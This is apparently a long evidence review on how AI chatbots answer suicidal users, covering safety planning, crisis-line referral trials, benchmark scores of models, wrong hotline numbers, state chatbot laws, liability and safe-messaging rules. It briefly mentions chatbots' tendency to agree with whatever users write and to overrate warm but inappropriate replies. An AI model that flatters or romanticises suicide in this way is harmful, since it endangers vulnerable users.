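Safety planning has some of the best evidence among the practices brief enough for a single conversation. The helper and the person work out the plan together, which is why Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988, the US crisis line, isn't a safety plan. The best-known evaluation, by Barbara Stanley and colleagues in 2018, compared emergency departments in US veterans' hospitals that offered suicidal patients safety planning and follow-up phone calls with others that gave their usual care. Patients who received both the plan and the calls showed less suicidal behaviour in the following months and were more likely to attend mental health treatment.

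That study has two weaknesses that matter for chatbots. The hospitals were not assigned at random, so their patients or staff may have differed in other ways. And because patients received both the written plan and the follow-up calls, the study can't separate their effects. A digital plan that a user fills in alone, such as the one Claude's crisis banner links to, doesn't include the calls, so it is only part of what Stanley and colleagues tested.

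Keeping in touch after a crisis may help by itself. Dazzi and colleagues describe a French trial of 605 people who had recently attempted suicide. Those reached by phone a month later were significantly less likely to attempt suicide again within 13 months than those who received no call. But people who answer the phone a month after an attempt may already be doing better than people who don't.

An older trial by Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom is unusual because it counted suicide deaths. They sent short letters expressing concern, with no demands, to a randomly chosen half of former psychiatric inpatients who had declined further treatment. Early on, fewer patients died by suicide in this half than in the other, though the difference later faded. The letters came from a staff member who had met the patient, and nobody knows how much of the effect depended on that.

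Dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured treatment that teaches people to tolerate distress, regulate emotion and handle relationships, has stronger evidence than either. Saltz and Leibowicz describe it as among the most rigorously supported ways to reduce both suicide attempts and self-injury. Zuromski and colleagues report that it reduces suicidal thoughts in young people, and that most other psychosocial treatments have low or insufficient evidence. But these findings are for a full course of therapy. A paced-breathing exercise offered by a chatbot is only one skill from that course, and the trials don't show that teaching it once during a crisis prevents suicide attempts or self-injury. The exercise may still help someone get through a few difficult minutes, which is reason enough to offer it as long as nobody describes it as treatment.

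### Crisis lines

Chatbots recommend crisis lines more often than anything else, but crisis lines are hard to study because researchers can't ethically leave a random half of suicidal callers without an answer. Most studies compare how callers feel at the start and end of a conversation. In one study that Dazzi and colleagues summarise, 101 adolescents who received telephone counselling for suicidal thoughts were less angry, hopeless, agitated and urgently suicidal afterwards. The result is encouraging, but people tend to phone at their worst moment, and some would have felt better an hour later without the call. The same doubt applies to any evaluation of 988 that relies on what callers report at the end of the call.

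Text-based crisis services are the closest human equivalent of a chatbot. Zuromski and colleagues conclude that these services reduce short-term distress and that young people find them helpful, but that there isn't enough evidence that they affect suicidal thoughts and behaviour. All four authors work for one such service, Crisis Text Line, so they had no obvious motive to understate the benefits.

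In 2013, Madelyn Gould and colleagues avoided the ethical problem by randomising training for crisis counsellors instead of help for callers. Some counsellors took a two-day course called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) and others did not. According to Coohey and colleagues, observers rated the trained counsellors better on only four of 18 skills. They more often linked what callers said to suicidal thoughts, asked about reasons for living, asked about ambivalence toward dying, and explored which friends or relatives callers could turn to. A chatbot could do all four in text, and the last is similar to helping users reach other people, which Ajmani and colleagues recommend.

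### Gatekeeper training

Gatekeeper training is based on the assumption that suicidal people mostly talk to people who are not clinicians. Trainees learn to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them to it. Courses range from about an hour (Question, Persuade, Refer) to two days (ASIST, which more than two million people have completed). One of the experts Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether chatbots are more like gatekeepers than emergency services. The comparison is a good one because a gatekeeper needs no clinical licence and helps mainly by being there when the subject comes up.

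The evidence for gatekeeper training is mostly about its effects on the trainees, though. In one of the best trials, from 2008, Peter Wyman and colleagues randomly assigned schools to train their staff in Question, Persuade, Refer either earlier or later. Trained staff reported knowing more and feeling more confident. But the training mainly increased how often staff asked students about suicide if they already talked with students about their distress. That limit may apply less to chatbots, because people already confide in them.

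Coohey and colleagues note that many studies have found improvements in trainees' self-reported attitudes, knowledge and confidence, but that much less is known about whether trainees become better at helping. Several evaluations of ASIST found no improvement in skills. Coohey's team suspected that the standard test was at fault, so they built a new one around the skills ASIST teaches. In a small comparison, the gap between trainees' and experts' answers fell from 21.9 points to 15.6 among 20 people who took ASIST, and from 23.4 to 22.2 among 17 who took unrelated training. This shows that people learn what the course teaches, but not whether suicidal people are better off for having talked to them.

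Newer trials have the same limitation. *The efficacy of the "Talk-to-Me" suicide prevention and mental health education program* used students' scores on a written test as its primary outcome. *The Web-Based Recognise and Respond Gatekeeper Training Program* measured responses to suicide by having participants rate possible replies to five statements. So the practice that a chatbot most resembles has been tested mainly through written assessments.

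### Practices that rest on consensus

Much of the advice on how to talk to a suicidal person comes from asking experts. Ross, Kelly and Jorm (2014), in *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, used the Delphi method, in which panels rate statements over several rounds. They chose it because they considered the subject unsuited to randomised trials. One panel had 41 suicide prevention professionals and the other had 35 advocates with lived experience. The guidelines include only the 164 statements, out of 436, that at least 80% of each panel endorsed.

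The result is directly relevant to the conflict between clinicians and people with lived experience, because each group had a veto. However, the groups had reason to agree, since the advocates came from mental health organisations, many of which work closely with professionals, and people who distrust such organisations were unlikely to be on the panel. The guidelines are also for friends and family, who, unlike a chatbot, can stay with someone in person overnight.

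### How far clinicians agree on a good reply

The revised Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2) measures how closely someone's judgment of replies to patients matches that of specialists. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as 24 remarks by imaginary patients, each followed by two possible replies. For example, one patient doubts that anyone cares whether they live or die. One helper replies that the patient seems to feel isolated, and the other asks why the patient thinks nobody cares any more. The test-taker rates each of the 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate).

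The score is the total distance between those ratings and the average ratings of an expert panel. If the experts averaged +1.8 for a reply and a nurse gave it +3, this would add 1.2 to the nurse's score. Lower scores are better, but the lowest possible score is 12.9 because the experts' averages are fractions and test-takers have to answer in whole numbers.

The last column of the table divides each score by 48 to show how far a typical rating lay from the experts' average. The human scores come from earlier studies that McBain and colleagues collected. The expert baseline comes from MachineWisdomAI's *Benchmarking Language Models for Clinical Safety*, a public collection of SIRI-2 data and code, and is apparently a typical panel member's score measured against the panel's average.

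| Group | SIRI-2 score | Average distance per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline | 32.5 | 0.7 |
| US master's-level counsellors, after training | 41.0 | 0.9 |
| US doctoral students in clinical psychology | 45.4 | 0.9 |
| Belgian crisis line volunteers, experienced | 47.5 | 1.0 |
| Belgian general practitioners | 51.1 | 1.1 |
| US master's-level counsellors, before training | 54.7 | 1.1 |
| Italian psychiatrists | 55.7 | 1.2 |
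| Italian general practitioners | 91.1 | 1.9 |

If that reading of the baseline is right, specialists typically differ from their own consensus by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. They mostly agree on which replies are good and which are bad, but not on how good or bad they are. Other clinicians agree with them less, and a professional title is a poor guide to how closely someone will agree. Belgian volunteers scored better than Italian psychiatrists, although translation and local habits may explain some of the difference. A company that claims its chatbot replies as "a clinician" would should therefore specify which clinicians it means.

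A good SIRI-2 score also doesn't prove that someone can help. Neimeyer and Oppenheimer found in *Concurrent and Predictive Validity of the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory* that scores did not correlate with ratings of the same people after a personal interview. Training can even worsen a score if it convinces someone that a good reply is excellent, because they may raise their rating from +2 to +3 and overshoot the experts' average. Coohey and colleagues think this is one reason that evaluations of ASIST found so little effect. The expert panel dates from a 1997 paper, so the test measures agreement with specialists from a generation ago.

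Chatbot scores on this test are now mostly of historical interest, because the strongest models score too well for it to distinguish between them. Lower scores are better. In July 2024 McBain and colleagues recorded 36.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45.7 for ChatGPT-4o and 54.5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three rated replies as more appropriate than the experts did. MachineWisdomAI later tested nine models, the newest from 2025, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4, scored 19.5, well below the expert baseline. More detailed instructions alone improved the nine models' average from 50.2 to 41.0, about two-thirds of the gain that the US counsellors made through training.

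All nine models in those tests overrated replies that experts had judged inappropriate, and Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots did this especially with replies that sounded warm. Newer models may no longer do this, but testers who want to check should include replies that are warm but inappropriate. McBain and colleagues acknowledge that judging replies differs from giving them. Newer benchmarks instead have clinicians rate whole simulated conversations, and in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* the clinicians' ratings agreed fairly well (a reliability of 0.77).

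### What a clinician has that a chatbot lacks

A clinician usually knows something about the patient's past, including earlier attempts, and can see or hear the patient. Clinicians also accept a duty of care and are bound by enforceable legal rules about when they must act, two differences that Saltz and Leibowicz stress. They can arrange an appointment for the next day, phone a relative or, in an emergency, have the patient admitted to hospital. Chatbots have gained partial substitutes in the past year, such as ChatGPT's safety summaries and its option to notify a trusted contact, but a company that alerts a friend has far less control over what happens next than a hospital does.

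However, if companies gave chatbots all of a clinician's powers to act, people who turn to chatbots because they fear those powers might stop disclosing suicidal thoughts to them.

Clinicians also fall well short of the ideal. McCabe and colleagues cite a British inquiry which found that most people who died by suicide had been classified as low risk at their last contact with mental health services. In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* (McCabe, Sterno and colleagues, 2017), suicidal ideation came up in only 77 of 319 recorded outpatient visits to British mental health services. Saltz and Leibowicz note that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. For many users, the immediate alternative to a chatbot is no help at all, so a practice can be worth adopting even if a chatbot does it less well than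 a good therapist.

### Which findings survive the change

The finding that asking about suicide does no harm is probably the one that applies best to chatbots. Several of the studies behind it used questionnaires, so the result doesn't depend on a trusting relationship or even on another person being in the room. Chatbots could differ more from the studies in what happens after the question. Study participants have usually agreed to take part and know that a research team is responsible for the questions. A user who answers yes to a chatbot and then gets only a phone number may feel worse for having answered. None of these studies tested a system that might ask the same person the same question every night for a month.

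Safety planning should partly carry over to chatbots. A chatbot can take someone through the steps patiently at any hour, and the person keeps the finished plan. It can suggest putting lethal means out of reach but can't check that this has happened. It also has to follow up on inadequate answers. If the only contact someone names is a person they have just fallen out with, it should ask who else they could contact.

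There is some direct evidence that software can help with this kind of work. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reviewed 11 studies, including a pilot randomised trial of Jaspr Health, a chatbot designed for suicidal patients in emergency departments. Patients who used it received significantly more evidence-based care. But hospital staff were close by, and the trial measured the care patients received rather than whether it prevented suicide attempts. The result is much stronger support for using software alongside clinicians than for leaving a suicidal user alone with a general-purpose chatbot.

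Follow-up messages are the most doubtful case for chatbots. A letter from a nurse shows the recipient that someone remembers them, whereas an automatic message costs a company nothing to send, and the recipient knows it. Automatic messages might still work, perhaps by reminding people of their safety plan, but Motto and Bostrom's result is weak evidence that they would. They could also draw people back to the chatbot who would otherwise have called a friend.

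The analogy is weakest at the gatekeeper's last step, connecting the person to help. A teacher can walk a student to the school counsellor. This is a warm handoff, a referral in which the helper makes the connection directly. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety. It is not known whether it would work as well for a chatbot to connect a suicidal user to a counsellor, and Zuromski and colleagues call for trials.

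There is little evidence from mental health chatbots themselves to fill these gaps. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of chatbot interventions built on language models had been rigorously tested to see whether they work. Until more trials exist, designers have to borrow practices from human care, and they should favor those that depend least on who is helping.

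### Grading the practices

In the table, "strong" means several controlled studies that agree, "moderate" means at least one good controlled study with important limits, and "weak" means uncontrolled studies or studies of helpers only. The last column is a judgment about general-purpose chatbots, because almost none of these practices has been tested in one.

| Practice | What the evidence concerns | Strength | Fit to a chatbot |
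|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly about suicide | No average increase in ideation or distress | Strong on safety, weak on benefit | Good, if a useful reply follows the answer |
| Safety planning with follow-up calls | Less suicidal behaviour | Moderate | Good for the plan, poor for the calls |
| Brief follow-up by letter or phone | Fewer repeat attempts, and fewer deaths in one trial | Moderate | Doubtful, since a human sender may be essential |
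| Dialectical behaviour therapy | Fewer attempts and less self-injury | Strong | Poor for the full course, fair for single coping skills |
| Crisis line conversations | Less distress by the end of the conversation | Weak | Good as a referral, unproven as a model to imitate |
| Gatekeeper training | Trainees' knowledge and confidence | Moderate on knowledge, weak on helping | Good for asking and persuading, poor for connecting |
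| Warm handoff | Better results than electronic referral for depressed or anxious adolescents | Weak for suicidal people | Possible only with a human service ready to answer |
| Expert-endorsed ways of talking | Agreement among professionals and people with lived experience | Consensus only | Good for wording, poor where the advice requires being there |

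## The first reply: asking about suicide and offering a crisis line

Suppose a user in the United States writes that they keep thinking about killing themselves. A chatbot could reply with little more than a phone number:

> If you are thinking about suicide, call or text 988.

Or it could acknowledge what the person said, ask about their safety and then make the same referral:

> I'm sorry it hurts this much, and I'm glad you told me. Are you thinking of killing yourself right now? You can call or text 988 at any hour. Is there someone you trust who could be with you tonight?

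The longer reply adds an acknowledgement, a question and a suggestion to involve someone the person knows. The evidence for these additions varies a lot.

### Acknowledging, asking and referring in one message

Hardly any of the chatbot users in the Varadarajan survey objected to referral itself, and clinicians complain when a chatbot leaves it out. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists reviewed how seven chatbots handled a suicidal user. Only three gave a specific phone number, and two of those gave it two messages after the user disclosed suicidal ideation. The therapists thought the chatbots should have given the number immediately. Nobody seems to have asked the general public about referral on its own.

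Opinions differ more over form and timing. The reply that chatbot users ranked highest acknowledges the person before giving resources, and replies that keep the conversation going appealed more to users at higher risk than to the others. The therapists wanted chatbots to be more directive and to assess risk, and they found vague encouragement ("there are many reasons to stick around") unhelpful. Wojciech Pichowicz, a doctor in Wrocław who has tested chatbots, went further, telling the news service Science in Poland that a chatbot should say explicitly that it cannot help and that the user should seek professional help at once. However, the gatekeeper course Question, Persuade, Refer puts the referral last.

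A chatbot can acknowledge what the person said, ask about suicide and give a crisis line number in the same message, so the dispute over timing matters less than it seems. Someone who closes the app after reading that message still has the number, which they wouldn't if it contained only questions. If the person replies that they are about to attempt suicide, the next message should start with the emergency number.

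No trial has compared the two sample replies. The case for the question is stronger, because asking about suicide does no harm on average and the answer determines what the chatbot should do next, while the case for the acknowledgement rests on what people say they prefer. Users also value honesty about a chatbot's limits, which Pichowicz's wording provides, but a person who has just disclosed a wish to die could easily hear "I cannot help you" as a rejection. A chatbot can say it isn't a crisis service without implying that the conversation is over.

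### Whether people follow online referrals

The first large trial took place on Koko, then a peer support app. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, studied 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. All saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control group then went back to using Koko, while the app asked the other users how likely they were to use the services. Only 21.8% answered "very likely". Those who didn't could choose common worries from a menu and read two or three sentences about each. Users who feared a police visit, for instance, learned that this happens in less than 1% of cases.

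The most common reasons for reluctance were just wanting to chat (53.1%), not wanting the police called (42.5%) and feeling that one's thoughts were too intense (30.7%). The last is worrying because it could keep away the people crisis lines are most meant to help.

In a follow-up typically about 11 hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group reported having tried one of the services, but only 41.3% of participants answered. If we count everyone who didn't answer as not having tried, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or about one extra person trying a service for every 23 who got the added step. The trial also can't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of asking people how likely they were to seek help.

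Both percentages depend on self-report, which may be unreliable. Among people who had told the app it had flagged them by mistake, 40.7% later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had concealed a real crisis. People may also have said yes too readily when asked whether they had "tried" a resource, perhaps because they had tapped a link.

A later Koko trial, *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023), found a much larger effect. It randomly assigned users flagged by social media platforms to receive either the 988 number or a one-minute exercise designed to support hope and help-seeking. Of those who got the exercise, 78.0% reported using the resources provided, compared with 38.6% of those who got only the number. Ten minutes later, their hopelessness had also fallen by about a third of a standard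 deviation more than the other group's. But the two groups may not have received the same resources, so the result doesn't show that twice as many people phoned 988. Koko's co-founder Robert Morris is an author of both papers, which makes independent replication more valuable.

The closest evidence comes from a Dutch trial that recorded clicks instead of asking people what they had done. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited 1,222 visitors to the national helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to contact it. Everyone named their main reason for holding back, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. Half then read a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help. The other half read the site's standard advice. Among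 those who finished, 33.1% of the first group and 35.7% of the second clicked through to the helpline, so the tailored message did not measurably increase clicks. It slightly raised people's own estimates of how likely they were to contact the helpline later, but those estimates are weaker evidence than clicks.

Putting the helpline one tap away might matter more than a well-written argument for contacting it. At the end of the trial, participants chose between a button to exit and a button for the helpline, and about a third of each group clicked the helpline button. Fewer than 10% of people who take the site's ordinary self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. This isn't a fair comparison, because the trial's volunteers may have been unusually cooperative, but a chatbot company could test the idea cheaply.

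Repeated referral looks less promising. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) adapted the Koko method for the phones of 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts. Over two weeks, the tool appeared 221 times to 36 people who had just reported some suicidal intent. They responded to it 87% of the time, but in follow-up surveys an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service. In 46% of those surveys, people said they hadn't thought it would help, and in 42% they said they had handled things themselves.

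The study had no control group, and the tool appeared even at low levels of intent, when many people had no urgent need to call anyone. Still, some of the participants' doubts weren't misconceptions that a short message could correct. The 25 who had phoned a crisis line before rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. A regular chatbot user who has had a bad call is similarly unlikely to change their mind after seeing the number repeatedly.

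When ResourceBot asked users which kind of service they wanted to see, they chose text services 81 times and phone services 19 times. In the first Koko trial, 13.7% of reluctant users gave the lack of a phone as a reason for their reluctance. The reply should therefore mention text as well as calls, as both sample replies do, even though this makes it longer.

Where the hotline number appears may also matter. The first study in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) showed an advertisement for the national hotline to Americans who searched for suicide-related terms. Over 16 days, 16,505 displays led to 664 clicks and 101 calls, at $13.57 per call. Although the paper's subtitle describes a randomised controlled trial, this study had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the callers would have found the number anyway.

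Google's own hotline banner was probably already on many of those search pages. Onie and colleagues suggest "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring anything that looks like a banner, as one explanation for the clicks. If chatbot users have the same habit, a number in the reply itself will reach some people who overlook a separate panel, so it makes sense to use both.

The second study, in Australia, did randomise people, but only between a general web page and one tailored to their age. Tailoring didn't increase engagement, which the researchers defined broadly enough to include staying on the page for two minutes. About 25% of visitors to the general page engaged, compared with 21% on the tailored pages. People who had searched for explicitly suicidal phrases were less likely to click the advertisement (3.5%) than people who had searched for related troubles such as debt or loneliness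 (5.1%).

These studies show that some people follow a plain online referral, but the share depends heavily on how researchers measure it. None of them tested a general-purpose chatbot or tracked whether a referral led to an answered call.

### Suggesting a friend, or connecting the user to a person

In the Varadarajan survey, users were more likely to contact someone they trusted if the chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer. The last sentence of the longer sample reply is based on that correlation, which no trial has tested. The suggestion has little downside, and it gives an alternative to people who will never phone a stranger. "Someone you trust" is better wording than "your family", because for some users the family is the problem. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*, an account of Transluce's August evaluation, reports that chatbots such as ChatGPT have become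 more consistent at pointing users in open crisis toward friends, family or outside support.

A warm handoff to a human helper would go further than displaying a crisis line's number. In *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, argues that displaying 988 has become the gold standard with little data to show that it works. He wants chatbots to connect people to crisis services, or to navigators who book appointments for them. He cites only one of several studies of uptake, but the others do little to weaken his point.

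The evidence for warm handoffs is indirect, because it comes from adolescents with depression or anxiety. No published trial appears to have tested a handoff from a chatbot to a crisis counsellor. If the user agrees, a text conversation with a counsellor could open in the same window, and the chatbot could pass on a short summary with the user's permission. This would spare users the effort of starting again with a stranger and might suit people who "just want to chat", but it wouldn't by itself reassure those who fear the police.

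Capacity is also a problem. If 1% of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate accepted a handoff, crisis services worldwide would have to staff 12,000 more conversations every week. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a literature review, notes that some commercial chatbots already offer immediate support from professionals, but usually for a fee. Partnership on AI's list of unsolved questions also includes how to design handoffs for users who would rather talk to AI.

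### Giving a number that works

A referral to a crisis line is useless if the number is wrong. In August 2025, Pichowicz and two colleagues published tests of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that none met the researchers' criteria for an adequate response, with 15 rated marginal and 14 inadequate. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country.

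Many of these were US numbers, given when the user hadn't mentioned a location, which is a predictable mistake for models trained on so much American text. According to Pichowicz, only slightly more than half gave the correct local number even after the user had named their country, which is harder to excuse. A person in Poland or India who finds the courage to call could reach nobody.

Other testers found different errors. When Futurism posed as a suicidal customer, Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, often gave wrong hotline numbers, some with the wrong number of digits. ChatGPT gave CrisisTalk, a publication about crisis care, the US lifeline's old number instead of 988, which had replaced it in July 2022. The old number still forwards callers, so giving it does much less harm than giving one that doesn't connect.

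Some chatbots gave no crisis line number. In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek named specific resources in 83% of its replies, and Claude and Gemini did so almost as often. ChatGPT and Llama named them much less often, and Grok 3 never did. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that an open-source model nearly always expressed empathy and urged the user to seek help, but didn't consistently name a specific service. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests, so the results show what to check for in today's chatbots but not how they behave.

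The best remedy is to take the number from a maintained directory instead of relying on the model's training data. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes such a system, developed with ThroughLine, a company that specialises in helplines, which lets users reach local helplines in one click. If the user's location is unknown, the chatbot should ask for it and meanwhile make clear which country its number serves. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) recommends matching the referral to the user's language as well as their location. The journal version by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested relied on formulaic responses.

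Sometimes the chatbot doesn't reply at all. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn describes a journalist who told Claude in early 2025 that she was suicidal and needed help right now. The app displayed a notice that she had reached her message limit. She argues that a chatbot should respond to an emergency even then, which seems right, since a fixed message with a local crisis line would cost the company almost nothing.

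### What the chatbot laws require

Some US states now require the referral by law, according to *AI Chatbots: Companionship & Minors* (Allmann, 2026), a report for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. New York was first, in 2025, to require operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm. California's SB 243 followed the same year. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot isn't human and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

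Legislators in 34 states proposed about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 of them had become law by the end of July. Several states modelled their proposals on SB 243. Most of the proposals require companies to detect crises, refer users to help such as the national hotline, and report on safety, and have the state's attorney general enforce these requirements. Congress has not yet passed a bill, but the House has approved one that would require chatbots to give crisis resources to minors.

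It isn't always clear which chatbots these laws cover. Allmann warns that long lists of exemptions may exclude mainstream chatbots, and that nobody has defined terms such as "reasonable efforts". None of the common provisions she lists covers whether the chatbot should acknowledge the person, ask a question or offer to connect them to someone. Both sample replies would probably satisfy a duty to refer.

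### Whether liability makes the first reply worse

Critics think companies facing such laws will give users only a crisis line number. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, law professor Miers and her student Yeh argue that lawmakers expect chatbot providers to prevent suicide, which no provider can always do. Any conversation that someone later links to a death then becomes a legal risk. They expect companies to protect themselves by pushing 988 at the first mention of distress or by ending the conversation. Some users feel ashamed or frustrated by this and stop disclosing. Miers and Yeh propose considering a liability shield like Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

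Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* adds that, because even specialists often can't predict suicide, companies can't tell which conversations will lead to a lawsuit and will be defensive in all of them. The essay mainly criticizes California's law, but it also mentions a New York bill that would go further and bar chatbots from discussions suited to licensed professionals. Such a ban could rule out the longer sample reply.

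The incentive is real, but the critics treat two kinds of legal pressure as one. A law that requires a protocol sets a definite requirement, which a company can meet while its chatbot keeps talking to the user. After a death, though, a company can be sued for not having done more, and no protocol fully protects it from that. The critics' reasoning fits these lawsuits much better, and they don't depend on the new laws. OpenAI already faced five wrongful death suits in November 2025. Some bills would add to both kinds of pressure. One of the two Virginia proposals would impose penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, counting each day separately, and would let harmed users sue.

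So far, the largest companies haven't behaved as the critics predicted. After California passed SB 243, Google moved from redirecting suicidal users to showing them a crisis panel that stays on the screen while the conversation continues. Smaller firms with fewer lawyers may behave differently. A crisis line number alone is also more useful than the critics imply, since nearly two in five people in the control groups of both Koko trials reported using what they had received.

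Allmann argues that voluntary commitments did little to reduce the harms of social media, that waiting for conclusive science delayed any remedy, and that companies withheld the necessary data. She thinks AI companies have not shown enough commitment to safety to be trusted without legislation. Some supporters of legislation wanted a tougher law in California, and many advocacy groups withdrew their endorsement of SB 243 after industry representatives obtained changes. Allmann accepts that we have little evidence that chatbot design causes harm across the population, and that the legal remedies are untested. She therefore recommends reviewing any law after a year and requiring companies to report, among other things, how many crisis referrals their chatbots make and under what conditions.

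That proposal would be more useful if companies also had to report how many users tapped the link or reached a counsellor. Otherwise a company could improve its figures by showing the crisis line number more often, which is what the critics fear. A liability shield without conditions would also protect a company whose chatbot gives out dead phone numbers. Lawmakers could combine the two by limiting the shield to companies that keep their crisis line numbers correct, let the conversation continue after a referral and publish data on what users do next.

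## Answering questions about suicide and withholding method information

Many users ask chatbots how common suicide is, how to help a suicidal friend, or which methods are most lethal. Answering every question would give some suicidal people information they could use to kill themselves, but refusing them all would turn away students, worried parents and people asking for help. Journalists have faced a similar problem for decades, and their solution is safe messaging, a set of guidelines for discussing suicide in public without encouraging it.

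Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* that the World Health Organization's guidelines advise against describing methods in detail and emphasise referral to crisis services. Such guidelines also ask journalists not to glamorise a death and to report on people who came through a suicidal crisis.

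### The evidence from the media

Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, name the two effects behind this advice. Stories that describe methods can increase suicides (the Werther effect, after a Goethe novel whose hero kills himself), and stories about coping with a crisis can prevent them (the Papageno effect). Papageno, a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, considers suicide but takes another path (Nieman Lab).

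Most of the evidence for the Werther effect concerns famous people. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies and found that suicides rose by 13% on average in the 28 days after the media reported a celebrity's suicide (summarised in the University of Bristol's *Suicide and the media*, 2020). When reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (highlighted in a summary by SPS, an NHS medicines advice service). Some of those people might otherwise have died by another method, but switching methods can't explain a rise in total suicides. Reports about suicide in general showed no clear association with suicides.

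The effect also varies with who died. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a literature review, describes a Japanese study of 109 celebrity suicides, which found that suicides rose by 4.7% immediately afterwards. According to the review, imitation mainly follows the deaths of entertainers and politicians, and doesn't seem to follow those of business leaders or famous villains. If people imitate those they admire or identify with, a plain statistic in a chatbot's reply is unlikely to have the same effect.

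Evidence for the Papageno effect includes randomised trials, but they measure suicidal thoughts, not deaths. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, pooled such trials and found that the stories reduced suicidal thoughts among somewhat vulnerable people by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. They found no clear change in attitudes to seeking help. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* points out that the earlier trials all used the general population or online samples, so they provide little evidence about severely ill people.

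Most of the stories in these trials were much longer than a chatbot's reply because they came from newspapers, films, documentaries, websites and YouTube. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) provides experimental evidence that short posts can also help. The researchers modelled their posts on the Instagram account of Kevin Hines, who survived a suicide attempt and now speaks about recovery.

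### Which rules suit a private conversation

A chatbot talks to one person, who has usually raised the subject of suicide, and it can ask how that person is, whereas a newspaper can't check on its readers, many of whom weren't thinking about suicide until they saw the story.

The rule against giving method details carries over best from newspapers to chatbots. A chatbot may be more dangerous than a newspaper because it can tailor an answer to what the person has at home and take follow-up questions. Withholding the details can give a crisis more time to pass while the person is still searching. This is a reason to withhold them despite the usual objection that much of the same information is available through a search engine.

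The rule against romanticising suicide matters at least as much in private, given some chatbots' tendency to agree with whatever a user writes.

Other rules could silence people if a company copied them without thinking. For example, guidelines ask editors to keep suicide out of headlines, but a chatbot that avoided the word couldn't ask about suicide directly, and asking directly is the practice with the best safety evidence.

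The rule on methods should also apply only to what the chatbot writes. A user who says they have considered how they would do it has reached at least the third level of the Columbia scale. A filter that blocks messages that name a method cuts the user off when it is most important for the chatbot to ask whether they intend to act.

Recovery stories can be useful, but they have to come from real people, because a chatbot hasn't recovered from anything and inventing a story would be dishonest. Someone who has just disclosed a wish to die may feel that a stranger's happy ending changes the subject, so the chatbot could wait until later in the conversation to offer a story and let the person decide whether to hear it.

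### Thirty questions, rated by clinicians

Testing which questions chatbots answer is much easier than testing whether withholding an answer prevents deaths. Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published the standard test in 2025 in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. They wrote 30 questions about suicide statistics and policy, the process of attempting suicide, and advice for people in distress. Thirteen clinicians rated each question from 1 to 5 for the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. Based on their average ratings, six questions were very high risk, five high, ten medium, five low and four very low.

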